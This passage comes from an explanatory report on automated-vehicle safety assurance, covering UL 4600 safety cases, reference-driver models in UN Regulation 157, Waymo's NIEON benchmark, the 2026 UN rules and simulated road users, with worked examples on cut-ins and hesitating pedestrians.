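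This slightly overstates the point about scope. A table in the standard's introduction lists misuse "by other road participants" among the causes of harm it covers, and the introduction also mentions "divergent human expectations" as a source of hazardous behavior. But Okada and Gallina are right that including pedestrians in the scope doesn't give engineers a way to analyze them.

One proposal is to model the place, such as an intersection, with the automated vehicle as just one of its users. Its cases include a 2023 near miss in which a car stopped for pedestrians, then moved toward them while they were still crossing and steered around them. The change of viewpoint helps considerably with a pedestrian who turns back because a van fails to slow. An analyst looking out from the car sees the pedestrian reverse for no apparent reason, while one looking down on the street sees the van and can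 ask whether the car should have expected a hesitation as soon as the van failed to slow.

The car's own movement belongs in that analysis too. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* proposes measuring how well other people can anticipate what the vehicle will do, and treating this as part of SOTIF. A pedestrian who can see that the car is yielding may wait in the middle of the road for the van to pass.

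### UL 4600 and the safety case

In April 2018, a month after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, Michael Wagner, head of the safety company Edge Case Research, spoke about automated vehicles at an Underwriters Laboratories event. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* traces UL 4600 to the conversations that followed. Underwriters Laboratories, the standards body now called UL Standards & Engagement, published the standard in April 2020. Philip Koopman, of Carnegie Mellon University and Edge Case Research, was its lead technical contributor. The 31-member panel that approved it included people from Uber, Aurora, Intel, an insurer, a consumer group and the U.S. Department of Transportation.

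UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the third edition, which added examples for trucks. The American National Standards Institute's catalog entry, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), still lists this edition as current. Federal law does not require compliance with UL 4600, though California now has its own safety-case rule.

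UL 4600 describes how a developer can build and assess a safety case. The method is older than automated driving, and Wagner and Carlan trace it to British rules on major hazards at chemical plants. A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Training slides from Edge Case Research, *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020), express these as questions: "What does safe mean?", "Why do we think it's safe?" and "Where's the data?" The developer splits a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can directly support each one.

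Most of the standard's 291 pages list things to consider, called prompt elements. Each is classed as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Examples include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tire treads on fresh black asphalt. A developer need not address prompts that don't apply to its vehicle, but UL (2023) explains that a developer that rules something out must argue that the exclusion is safe. If the operational design domain excludes snow, the safety case must still cover snow that falls unexpectedly during a trip. By the same logic, a developer that excludes crowded streets would have to explain what the car does if a crowd fills the street during a trip, such as when a concert ends.

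UL 4600 explicitly covers people outside the vehicle. It lists ways that pedestrians, other road users and even people not using the road contribute to risk, through acts or failures to act, whether accidental or malicious. ISO 21448, by contrast, excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. One of UL 4600's examples is a crowd that has spilled into the street at a fire and moves without regard to normal traffic patterns. Under UL 4600, developers should also consider how behavior may change over the vehicle's life.

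UL Standards & Engagement gives "What happens if a pedestrian enters the roadway unexpectedly?" as a typical question involving prediction. The answer should describe how perception, prediction, braking and fallback behavior respond, and include the timing assumptions and supporting tests. The 2019 voting draft was more specific about perception. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that developers had to support a claim of acceptable performance with at least the rates of missed and phantom objects. A bad forecast about a correctly detected pedestrian would not affect either rate.

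### A case for the pedestrian who turns back

A developer might claim that, on city streets in its operational design domain, its cars will collide with returning pedestrians no more than once in 10 million hours. No single test can support a claim that broad, so the developer divides it into smaller claims. An honest developer also records the doubts that could overturn each one. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) builds on Assurance 2.0, a method from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that calls these doubts defeaters and makes them a formal part of the safety case.

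| Narrower claim | Evidence | Doubts that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car notices within 0.2 s that a pedestrian has stopped or turned | Hand-checked recordings from day, night and rain | The recordings contain few people with umbrellas or strollers, which hide a turn |
| The forecast allows for a return whenever a pedestrian stops within 1.5 m of the car's path | Forecasts compared with what people did in a city that supplied no training data | People may turn back more often for a driverless car than they did for human drivers |
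| The car slows for a hesitating pedestrian, and can stop if they return | Track tests with a moving dummy, and simulations that vary the moment of the turn | The dummy turns on schedule, and the simulated pedestrians come from the same data as the forecast |
| Slowing does not create a worse danger | Records of close calls with traffic behind | The pedestrian may take the slowing as an invitation and change direction again |

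The main claim could fail even if every row had strong evidence, because it assumes one dangerous encounter per 1,000 hours, and somebody has to check that rate by counting encounters. If the true rate is one per 100 hours, the car is allowed to fail in at most one encounter in 100,000, and the 30,000 failure-free tests are no longer enough.

The last row is the hardest to support with evidence, because the car's slowing changes what the pedestrian does. Recordings of pedestrians in front of other cars are therefore weak evidence about what pedestrians will do in front of this one. A track dummy provides even weaker evidence, since it doesn't respond at all.

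### Indicators after release

UL 4600 requires developers to keep testing the safety case once vehicles are on the road, using safety performance indicators. Wagner and Carlan distinguish these indicators from evidence, which developers collect before an assessment to show that a claim is true. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold is a warning that the claim may be false.

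Lagging indicators measure harm or near harm, such as crashes and close calls. For example, the developer could count how often a car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for a pedestrian who turns back. Leading indicators measure problems earlier in the chain of causes, so they give earlier warning. A good leading indicator here would be the share of pedestrians who turned back after the car had assigned less than a 1% chance of it at the moment they stopped, out of all those who turned back. If that share rises above, say, 5%, the second claim in the table is in doubt, perhaps long before anyone gets hurt. The developer should also track the number of dangerous encounters per 1,000 hours, since the whole calculation depends on it.

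Wagner and Carlan write that all the indicators should be within their limits at launch, but that confidence in them is low at that point because there is little data. Confidence grows as the fleet drives. If an indicator then shows that a claim is false, the response may have to include grounding the fleet while engineers find out why.

An indicator can also fail without anyone noticing. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, find that developers have many example indicators, but often no stated reason why each one contributes to safety. They propose further indicators to monitor whether the first set works. For example, if the car's tracking software loses pedestrians who turn quickly, those pedestrians are never counted and the leading indicator looks excellent. Staff who watched a random sample of crossings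 would find the missing pedestrians.

### No pass mark

According to UL, UL 4600 sets no performance or pass/fail criteria for safety. It also does not cover the ethics of deciding to release a product or what level of risk society should accept.

The safety case must set the standard of safety as well as show that the vehicle meets it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces this through the definitions. A vehicle is safe if its risk is acceptable as defined by the safety case, and a risk is acceptable if it is low enough to achieve the overall level that the safety case sets. Whoever writes the case therefore decides what "safe" means, so a developer could conform whether it accepts one collision in 1 million hours or one in 10 million.

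Conformance requires a self-assessment and an independent assessment, but the independent assessor may be an employee of the developer. Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm. Koopman explains in an unofficial 2021 guide, *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, that the independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team do the substantive technical assessment. The developer does not have to publish anything. "The only people that know about it are the people in the room," Koopman told Mobility Engineering. The assessment report covers how far the case meets the standard's requirements and leaves out what the case contains.

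For the returning pedestrian, an auditor of this kind would check that each claim is linked to some evidence and that the developer has considered the relevant prompts. The developer's own staff may be the only people who ever examine the technical question of whether one encounter per 1,000 hours is the right figure.

### What ISO/TS 5083 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

Two newer ISO documents supplement these standards. The first, ISO/TS 5083, covers the design, verification and validation of a whole automated driving system (ADS). According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, it mainly targets Levels 3 and 4 and extends ISO 26262 to vehicles whose driver is no longer the safety backup. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) describes it as complementary to UL 4600. UL 4600 supplies the structure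 of claims, and ISO/TS 5083 adds engineering principles, risk criteria, validation metrics, layers of verification and monitoring after deployment, including for cybersecurity. A developer could use ISO/TS 5083 to decide which tests belong in the evidence column of the table above.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI components. Developers use it together with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's charge. That software did not need ISO 21448 because it has no complex sensors, but a driving system needs all three standards. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer gives the AI system its own safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what these requirements should draw on, including the functions the system must perform, a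 definition of the inputs it may receive, safety analyses, and any insufficiencies found in operation. Developers must then show that their data covers those inputs. In the example, they need a large and varied enough set of recordings of people who stop and turn back.

This works well when prediction is a separate component, because the developer can require the forecast to allow for a return and then test it. When one network turns sensor data directly into a driving path, there may be no forecast to test, and the second claim in the table has nothing to refer to. The developer has to replace it with a claim about driving, such as that the car slows whenever a pedestrian stops within 1.5 m of its path. The developer could test this by replaying a recorded scene twice, changing only whether the pedestrian walks on or hesitates, and comparing the resulting paths. If the paths are the same,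 the hesitation had no effect on the network's output. If they differ in a thousand scenes, that is decent evidence about those scenes, but the developer still can't look inside the network to see whether it responds to the person or to something that usually accompanies hesitation, such as an oncoming van.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which describes the safety work behind BMW's Level 3 system, objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. The paper argues that existing standards don't show how to do this for Level 3 systems. With a single network, there are fewer components to divide the risk among, but the network has to meet almost the entire target itself, without a separate prediction or planning stage to catch its mistakes.

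### What developers have published

Uber's self-driving unit published its Safety Case Framework in July 2019, 16 months after the Tempe crash, and let anyone reuse it. Nat Beuse, then the unit's head of safety, told Mobility Engineering that the framework's top-level claim was that Uber's vehicles were "sufficiently safe to be on public roads". *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains how Waymo decides that a system is ready, and discusses UL 4600 as one of several suggested approaches. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) cites a 2023 Waymo paper on how the company determines the "absence of unreasonable risk". BMW's framework relies more on statistics than on the structure of the argument, and applies largely the same methods whether or not a component uses machine learning.

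Edge Case Research, which does not develop vehicles, has a safety case template that shows more of the argument than a description of methods would. Wagner and Carlan published its top nine levels. The main claim is that the automated driver is "safe enough" for its operational design domain. Three lines of argument support this claim: the company is trustworthy, its engineering was rigorous, and it deals properly with hazards it discovers in service.

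No one can test claims of "sufficiently safe", "safe enough" or "absence of unreasonable risk" without a number or a comparison. These documents describe how each company reasons, but they don't present a finished case with its evidence, which would be much harder to publish because it would contain test results, known weaknesses and proprietary designs.

Little is publicly known about who checked the finished cases. BMW's Level 3 system went through regulatory approval, so an authority outside the company had to accept it. Uber's framework came out before UL 4600 existed, so it could not have been assessed under that standard before its release. Waymo made its own readiness determinations, and federal law did not require an agency to approve them. If an independent assessor has since approved a developer's case under UL 4600, the developer has no duty to disclose it, and the assessor might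 be the developer's employee.

### Makers arguing for their own products

A company that writes its own safety case has an incentive to find it convincing. It chooses the claims, collects the evidence and, under UL 4600, defines "safe". Wagner and Carlan, who help companies write these cases, observe that regulators "often receive incomplete and optimistic views of risk". A good process also doesn't prove good performance, because a developer can consider every prompt in UL 4600, document every decision and still build a car that hits people who turn back.

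Koopman, who helped develop UL 4600, doesn't really dispute this. "We're not standardizing the product," he told Mobility Engineering. "We're standardizing the safety case." He said companies can choose their technology but not how they describe its safety, and that the standard's long list of prompts makes it harder to overlook something important. Beuse similarly warned against the appeal of getting "some stamp". The standard's scope describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

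They also had a practical reason to avoid a pass mark. In 2020 the industry had not settled on a design or a way of testing it, and nobody had the crash data to show how safe a good automated vehicle could be. Wagner and Carlan argue that demanding conclusive proof before the first deployment is unrealistic. They propose that developers combine testing, sound engineering, a good safety culture and close monitoring, and correct their estimates as the vehicles drive more miles.

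That reply was strong in 2020 but is weaker now, because robotaxis make enough trips for regulators to at least set limits on lagging indicators such as injury crashes. It is still fair for a new system, or for an existing one moving to a city where pedestrians have not encountered it.

The method also improves on a pass/fail test by forcing the developer to write down assumptions that someone else can challenge. A track test with a dummy might show that the car stops for a returning pedestrian, but it wouldn't reveal, as the safety case would, that the developer expects only one dangerous encounter per 1,000 hours. This helps only if the case has a reader who wants to find the mistake and has the data to do so, which UL 4600 doesn't guarantee. Under the UN rules, the reader will be an official, who could ask for the fleet's logs, count the returning pedestrians and redo the calculation.

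## Comparison with a model human driver

UL 4600 lets the developer decide how safe is safe enough, but regulators increasingly require an automated vehicle to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. British courts already judge whether a person drove carelessly by asking whether the driving fell below what they would expect of such a driver.

A court looks at everything the driver did, but engineers need a repeatable test, so they write the human as a short computer program called the reference driver. The program sets how long the driver takes to notice danger, how long it then takes to act, and how hard it can brake. Engineers run it through a simulated conflict. If the reference driver avoids the collision, the ADS must avoid it too. If the reference driver crashes, the authority may excuse an ADS that also crashes.

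### Cutting in at 15 m and at 7 m

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains a reference driver with published values. The regulation covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original text allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the current one allows up to 130 km/h. UN treaty records show that the regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties.

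Under the regulation, the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex gives guidance on what is preventable when another car cuts in, when the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals something in front of it, or when the car ahead brakes suddenly. The annex offers two models of a competent driver, the simpler of which has fixed delays.

Drivers wander a little within their lanes, so the fixed-delay driver ignores another car until its center has drifted more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. It then takes 0.4 s to judge the risk, and judges the situation dangerous only if the cars would collide within 2 s at their present speeds. If so, it takes another 0.75 s to start braking, and its braking builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

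Suppose the automated car is closing on the other car at 5 m/s (11 mph), and the other car keeps its speed as it cuts in. The model driver needs this much room:

| Stage | Time | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.4 s | 2.0 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 3.8 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 2.5 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.4 s | 0.5 m |
| Total | | 8.8 m |

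If the other car cuts in 15 m ahead, a collision is 3 s away and the model driver sees no danger yet. Even if the model driver starts to judge the risk only when the gap has shrunk to 10 m, it ends up 1.2 m behind the other car. The collision is preventable, so an ADS that hits the car fails.

If the gap starts at 7 m, it shrinks to 1.25 m before the model driver brakes. The model driver hits the other car about a quarter of a second later, at a closing speed of 4.6 m/s. Under this model the collision counts as unpreventable, which would excuse an ADS even if it had tracked the other car throughout and could have braked a second earlier.

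Other parts of the regulation narrow this excuse. The annex expects an ADS to prevent some collisions that are unpreventable by human standards, and the main text requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. There is also a separate formula for cut-ins. The system must avoid the collision if, when the other car's front tire is 0.3 m over the lane line, the time left before impact is more than

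closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 s by then. At 5 m/s, the formula gives 0.77 s, or a gap of 3.8 m.

In the 7 m case, if the other car starts with its tires 0.8 m from the line and moves sideways at 1.5 m/s, the gap is still about 4.6 m when its tire reaches the critical point. The ADS must therefore avoid a collision that the model driver could not. The formula allows it 0.35 s to respond, which is enough for a computer but generally too short for a person.

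### A driver who eases off earlier

The fixed-delay driver model does nothing until its delay has passed, then brakes as hard as it can. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, criticises this model because defensive drivers brake gently in advance to avoid emergencies. The centre's fuzzy safety model imitates these drivers and is now in the regulation's annex alongside the fixed-delay model.

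Fuzzy logic lets a gap count as partly safe, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scores the gap in two ways. The first score is for the case where the other car could brake at up to 7 m/s², and the model brakes gently, at up to 4 m/s², as this score gets worse. The second is for the case where the other car keeps its speed, and the model uses it to raise the braking to as much as 6 m/s² when a collision is close. The fuzzy driver has the same 0.75 s delay but doesn't spend 0.4 s judging the risk first.

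An automated car is travelling at 20 m/s when a car doing 15 m/s moves into its lane. The fuzzy driver begins to brake when the gap is less than about 53 m. It brakes at 2.8 m/s² when the gap is 40 m and at the full 4 m/s² by 34 m. The fixed-delay driver detects no danger until the gap is 10 m. If the other car cuts in 15 m ahead, the fuzzy driver never brakes harder than 4 m/s² and stays about 7 m behind. If the other car cuts in 7 m ahead, the fuzzy driver misses it by about 4 cm, so a collision in that case counts as preventable under the fuzzy model but not under the fixed-delay model.

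The Joint Research Centre compared its fuzzy model with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and the two models then in the regulation. Those three either did nothing or braked fully. Anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable scenarios, and the fuzzy model was the best at classifying real traffic. The centre was testing its own model, but it has published the software, so others can check its results. Carmakers and their suppliers were less enthusiastic about a change of model. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists a July 2021 paper from their associations, OICA and CLEPA, titled "Concerns with proposed ALKS performance model", written when the regulation's amendments were under discussion.

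### Foreseeable as well as preventable

Japan's criterion has the same two parts as the UN regulation's. A vehicle should not cause a collision that is both reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so a maker is excused if the collision was either not reasonably foreseeable or not preventable. The driver model associated with Japan's approach covers only whether a collision was preventable.

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes a way to quantify both. It treats a scenario as foreseeable if its likelihood in real traffic is above a threshold. Analysts estimate that likelihood from recorded traffic, including how often each combination of speeds and distances occurs. To assess preventability, they can simulate a skilled, attentive driver many times and find either the share of cut-ins in which the driver avoids a collision,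 or the speeds and gaps at which the driver is likely enough to avoid one.

Someone still has to choose the thresholds. A kind of cut-in that happens once in 10,000 hours of driving is foreseeable if the threshold is once in 100,000 hours, but unforeseeable if the threshold is once in 1,000. IEEE 2846 leaves the same decision open.

*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) finds that the result also depends on which parameters an analyst uses to describe a scenario, and that the size of this effect varies with the type of scenario, the driver model and the test criteria. Two laboratories could therefore start from the same recordings and regulation and disagree about which collisions a careful driver would have avoided.

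### Waymo's driver who never looks away

Waymo's reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), is a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the danger. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company uses NIEON to judge new software before cars run without a human driver. Real drivers glance at mirrors, passengers and phones, and *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data* (Kusano, 2023) acknowledges that they cannot be as consistently attentive as the model.

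A fixed delay doesn't suit city streets very well. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues argue in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that people's response times depend heavily on how an event unfolds, and that it is often unclear when to start timing. If a car creeps out of a side street, for example, an analyst could start when it first moves, when it crosses the stop line or when it enters the lane.

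Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, base the timing on surprise. A driver approaching the side street expects the other car to wait. The clock starts at the first evidence against this expectation, and *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes the response as the result of such evidence gradually accumulating. The time over which it accumulates is the ramp-up time. In the version that Kusano and colleagues use, response time is a straight-line function of it:

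response time = a + b × ramp-up time

Waymo fitted the model to recordings of human crashes and near-crashes in which the drivers were looking at the conflict. The model responds quickly when a car speeds through a red light, because the evidence is clear almost at once, and more slowly when a car creeps forward, because the evidence builds gradually. This is more realistic than assuming a response time of 1.15 s in both cases, but someone has to decide what the driver expected and when the surprise began. Kusano and colleagues say that applying the model to some scenarios takes expert judgment. Waymo can also adjust how strict the model is.

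Once NIEON responds, it can brake or swerve. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), its braking increases at a constant rate to a maximum, much as in the Japanese driver model. Waymo simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and counts the best of the three outcomes, whereas a person would have to choose one without knowing how it would end.

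| Reference driver | When it starts to respond | Delay before acting | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-delay model | The other car has drifted 0.375 m and a collision is less than 2 s away | 1.15 s | Brake at up to about 7.6 m/s² |
| Fuzzy safety model | The other car is moving across and the gap is no longer fully safe | 0.75 s | Brake gently at up to 4 m/s², or at up to 6 m/s² in an emergency |
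| NIEON | Evidence first contradicts what the driver expected | Depends on the ramp-up time | Brake or swerve, whichever turns out best |

Waymo groups scenarios by the type of conflict and the other party, such as a cyclist, and requires the ADS to perform comparably to or better than NIEON in each group, though not in every scenario. This prevents good results with cars from hiding bad results with cyclists, but a poor result in one scenario can still be hidden by the rest of its group. The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the test can't produce a crash rate.

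### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues tested the comparison on real crashes. Waymo had reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from about ten years in its service area near Phoenix, according to Axios' *Waymo study* (2021). In each simulation, the company replaced a human driver with its ADS. The ADS avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

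The comparison with NIEON used the 16 cases in which the ADS had to respond to someone else's surprising action and entered a conflict. It left out crashes in which another vehicle hit the ADS from behind. The results were:

| | Waymo's ADS | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 (75%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

NIEON made five of its six remaining collisions less severe and had no effect on the other. Its 84% suggests it is a demanding benchmark for emergency braking and swerving. The original drivers would have been a much easier benchmark to beat, because police had reported that many of them were impaired.

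The two drivers differ by only two prevented collisions, all the crashes come from one part of Arizona, and Waymo supplied the ADS, the reference driver and the simulation. SAE published the paper by Scanlon and colleagues in April 2026, with the same figures as Waymo's 2022 version. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) states that its goal was to examine a method rather than to set exact specifications.

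### The 2026 rules have no model driver

The two UN texts of June 2026, the Global Technical Regulation and Regulation No. 185, extend the human comparison to automated driving generally, including on city streets. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which covers the January draft, describes their central principle: an ADS must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver".

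The draft describes the system's duties toward other road users only briefly. Besides the rule that the system's driving must not cause a collision, Sidley quotes two requirements. The ADS "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" its driving, and if it cannot avoid a collision, it must try to make the collision less severe. Neither requirement specifies how early the system must respond, how hard it must brake or how much room it must leave a cyclist.

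Makers must supply and defend those details. They must run a safety management system, a set of audited procedures for managing safety from development until after the vehicles are on the road. They must also submit a safety case supported by evidence from track tests, road tests and simulation, and show that the simulation is credible. After release, they must monitor their vehicles and report critical and significant occurrences to the authorities. In UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely on these duties more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

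For a car that cuts in 7 m ahead, Regulation No. 157 provides a formula and two model drivers, while the new texts set out a principle. This difference is partly unavoidable, because motorway conflicts can be covered in a short list but nobody has a complete list for a city street. As a result, an official who receives a safety case has to judge the maker's version of a careful driver as well as the vehicle.

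The in-service reports could help with that. If vehicles keep having a kind of collision that was treated as unpreventable in the safety case, the authority can check the recordings and ask whether careful human drivers were avoiding it in the same place.

### The dispute over how to apply the standard

On May 31, 2026, weeks before the vote, the United Kingdom proposed adding an explanation of the human comparison to the guidance that will accompany the rules. The proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have vehicle makers allow for national differences and would let them use either a reference driver or a "behaviour-based" approach.

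A behavior-based approach would presumably list what careful drivers do, such as slowing beside a stopped school bus, and then check that the ADS does the same. This could cover anticipation, which a reference driver that only brakes can't. But the manufacturer could leave an inconvenient habit off the list, and regulators couldn't use the list to get a yes-or-no answer about a particular crash.

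A later version of the guidance text, also on GlobalAutoRegs, calls the careful driver a "technology-neutral comparator". It would let makers combine approaches, and says they must select, process and interpret data on human drivers appropriately. The choice of data matters because the average human crash rate includes crashes by people who were drunk, asleep or texting. An ADS could beat that average comfortably and still drive worse than a competent and careful person.

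*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found the same openness in Regulation No. 157, which defines unreasonable risk as a higher level of risk than that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". A manufacturer could base this comparison on crash statistics, traffic violations or even changes in traffic flow.

Governments have also disagreed about timing. Some wanted to finish the guidance early, and others feared that a new timetable would disrupt their national consultations, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The forum is due to consider adopting the guidance in March 2027, after the earliest date Regulation No. 185 can take effect. Even if adopted, the guidance won't settle the question with a binding rule, because it explains the rules "without introducing new obligations", according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026),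 a summary of the May draft.

British law sets a similar standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorized vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes Britain's roads safer overall. A fleet could achieve the second aim without the first. For example, it could reduce deaths overall by avoiding drunk driving, yet be slower than a careful driver to notice cyclists. The Act doesn't set a numerical standard for the careful driver either, so that is left to the principles and the officials who apply them.

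### Before the conflict starts

If the car in the earlier example, which cuts in 7 m ahead, had been catching up with a slow truck in its own lane, a careful driver might have guessed that it was about to pull out. If the automated car had slowed at just 1 m/s² for the 2 s before the cut-in, the gap would have been 9 m and the closing speed 3 m/s instead of 5 m/s. The fixed-delay driver would then have needed only 4.8 m to avoid a collision that was unpreventable without the early slowing.

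Waymo's test leaves this out by design. It gives NIEON the ADS's speed and position at the start of the conflict, so that any difference comes from braking or swerving alone. If the ADS approaches a row of parked cars too fast, the model driver does too. The comparison can show that a human would have braked no better from that speed, but not whether a careful human would have been going that fast. The same question also arises in Waymo's collision with a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

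Scanlon and colleagues distinguish avoiding a conflict from avoiding a collision, and acknowledge that their study measures only the second. Waymo also uses other methods to judge its driving. Some of the ADS's best driving doesn't appear among the 16 cases because it slowed down early and no conflict arose. But the evidence for this comes from comparing the ADS with the original human drivers, not with a careful driver.

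The fuzzy safety model does better, but its anticipation is mostly about distance. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) implements the model and specifies that it brakes in a cut-in only if four conditions hold. The other car must be ahead, slower, already moving sideways toward the automated car, and moving fast enough to reach its path in time. A car that is signalling but still stuck behind a truck meets only some of these conditions, so the model does not brake, although many people would already have eased off the accelerator.

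Regulation No. 157 requires "anticipatory behaviour in interaction with other road user(s)" and gives pedestrians and cutting-in vehicles as examples, but it attaches no number to this requirement. Its numerical rule for pedestrians is that the system, when driving at up to 60 km/h, must not hit a person in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. Neither of the annex's model drivers covers pedestrians.

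The fixed-delay driver would hit the pedestrian from the previous section, who stopped just past the car's path and turned back. The car was 12 m away and moving at 8 m/s when the pedestrian turned. The driver would start braking 1.15 s later, when the car was only 2.8 m away. A regulator using this model would call the collision unpreventable, although gentle braking when the pedestrian hesitated would have prevented it.

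This gap matters most on city streets, and formal tests have been slow to fill it. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) complained that the tests in the EU's draft rules for fully automated vehicles mainly covered encounters with other vehicles, even though the rules would apply in urban areas.

Better models may narrow the gap. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) proposes a single model of how human drivers avoid collisions, rather than separate components for different situations. Four of its authors worked for Waymo, which also funded part of the research, and pending patent applications may cover the techniques. Waymo's involvement is not improper, since few others have the data or motive to build such models, but a regulator that adopts one may be measuring a company's cars against a model driver that the company designed.

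The choice of model driver can change the result, as in the 7 m cut-in, where the fixed-delay driver crashes and the fuzzy driver avoids a crash by 4 cm. Regulation No. 157 lets a manufacturer take guidance from either, and the draft guidance for the new rules would allow even more choice. An authority could limit the effect of this freedom by requiring the manufacturer to name its reference driver before running the tests, or by running several models and looking most closely at the cases where some crash and others don't.

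## Simulated people and track tests

A reference driver stands in for the automated vehicle, and a test also needs stand-ins for other road users, such as the van in the next lane and the pedestrian at the curb. Engineers can replay recorded traffic in a simulator, simulate road users that react to the tested car, or put dummies on a track. Under the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on EUR-Lex), a replay is "open loop" testing because nothing in it responds to the tested system, while a test with simulated objects that respond is "closed loop".

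### One merge and four vans

Suppose an automated car records the traffic around it as it joins a freeway. It waits for a van travelling at a steady 25 m/s (56 mph) to pass, then merges behind it. Engineers later replay the recording with new software, which decides to merge ahead of the van instead. The car enters the lane 12 m in front of the van at 20 m/s and accelerates at 1 m/s². What happens next depends on the van:

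| What the van does | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeats the recording at 25 m/s | Hits the car after 4 s, at 1 m/s |
| Brakes at 1 m/s² after a delay of 1 s | Comes within 3.5 m of the car |
| Brakes at 3 m/s² at once | Stays at least 8.9 m behind |
| Speeds up at 1 m/s² to keep the car out | Hits the car after 2.4 s, at 5 m/s |

The replay ends in a collision that almost any driver would have prevented by easing off the accelerator. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) calls the tested car's departure from the recording "simulation drift". It finds that replayed road users seem far more aggressive than real ones because they never change course for anyone. Simple rule-based drivers have the opposite fault. The paper describes the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for keeping a safe distance, as "overly accommodating", and the third van behaves rather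 like it. A car that pushes in front of people would do well in a test with such drivers.

A replay can also make the new software look better than it is. If the van slowed in the recording because the recorded car merged ahead of it, the van will slow at the same moment in every replay. New software that delayed merging would then find a gap, even though on the road the van's driver would have had no reason to slow down.

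Replay is still a good way to test perception. Engineers can feed old sensor data to new software and check whether it detects the van, because detection doesn't depend on what the van does later.

### How simulated road users learn

A simulated road user is usually a neural network trained to imitate recorded road users. The network takes a map and about a second of traffic, and outputs probabilities for each person's next movement. Training raises the probability of the movement the person actually made. Some models select from a fixed set of short movements, much as a language model selects the next word.

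In a simulation, the network's output becomes its next input, so small errors accumulate. A simulated cyclist may drift toward the curb, into a position that is rare in the recorded data, which makes the network's next prediction worse. Closed-loop training reduces this problem by running the network for several seconds during training and correcting it when it strays.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) instead trains simulated drivers mostly by having them drive among copies of themselves. It uses a small amount of human data to make them drive more like people.

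Learned world models predict how a whole scene will develop, and some generate camera images as well as movements. A world model is useful for testing only if it keeps the automated car separate from the rest of the scene, so that engineers can replace its version of the car with their own software. Montali and colleagues made this separation a rule of their challenge.

### Scoring realism

Waymo launched the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition, in 2023. Entrants receive a map and 1.1 s of recorded movement for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. They must produce 32 versions of the next 8 s, in steps of 0.1 s. Waymo then uses those versions to estimate how probable the recorded outcome was.

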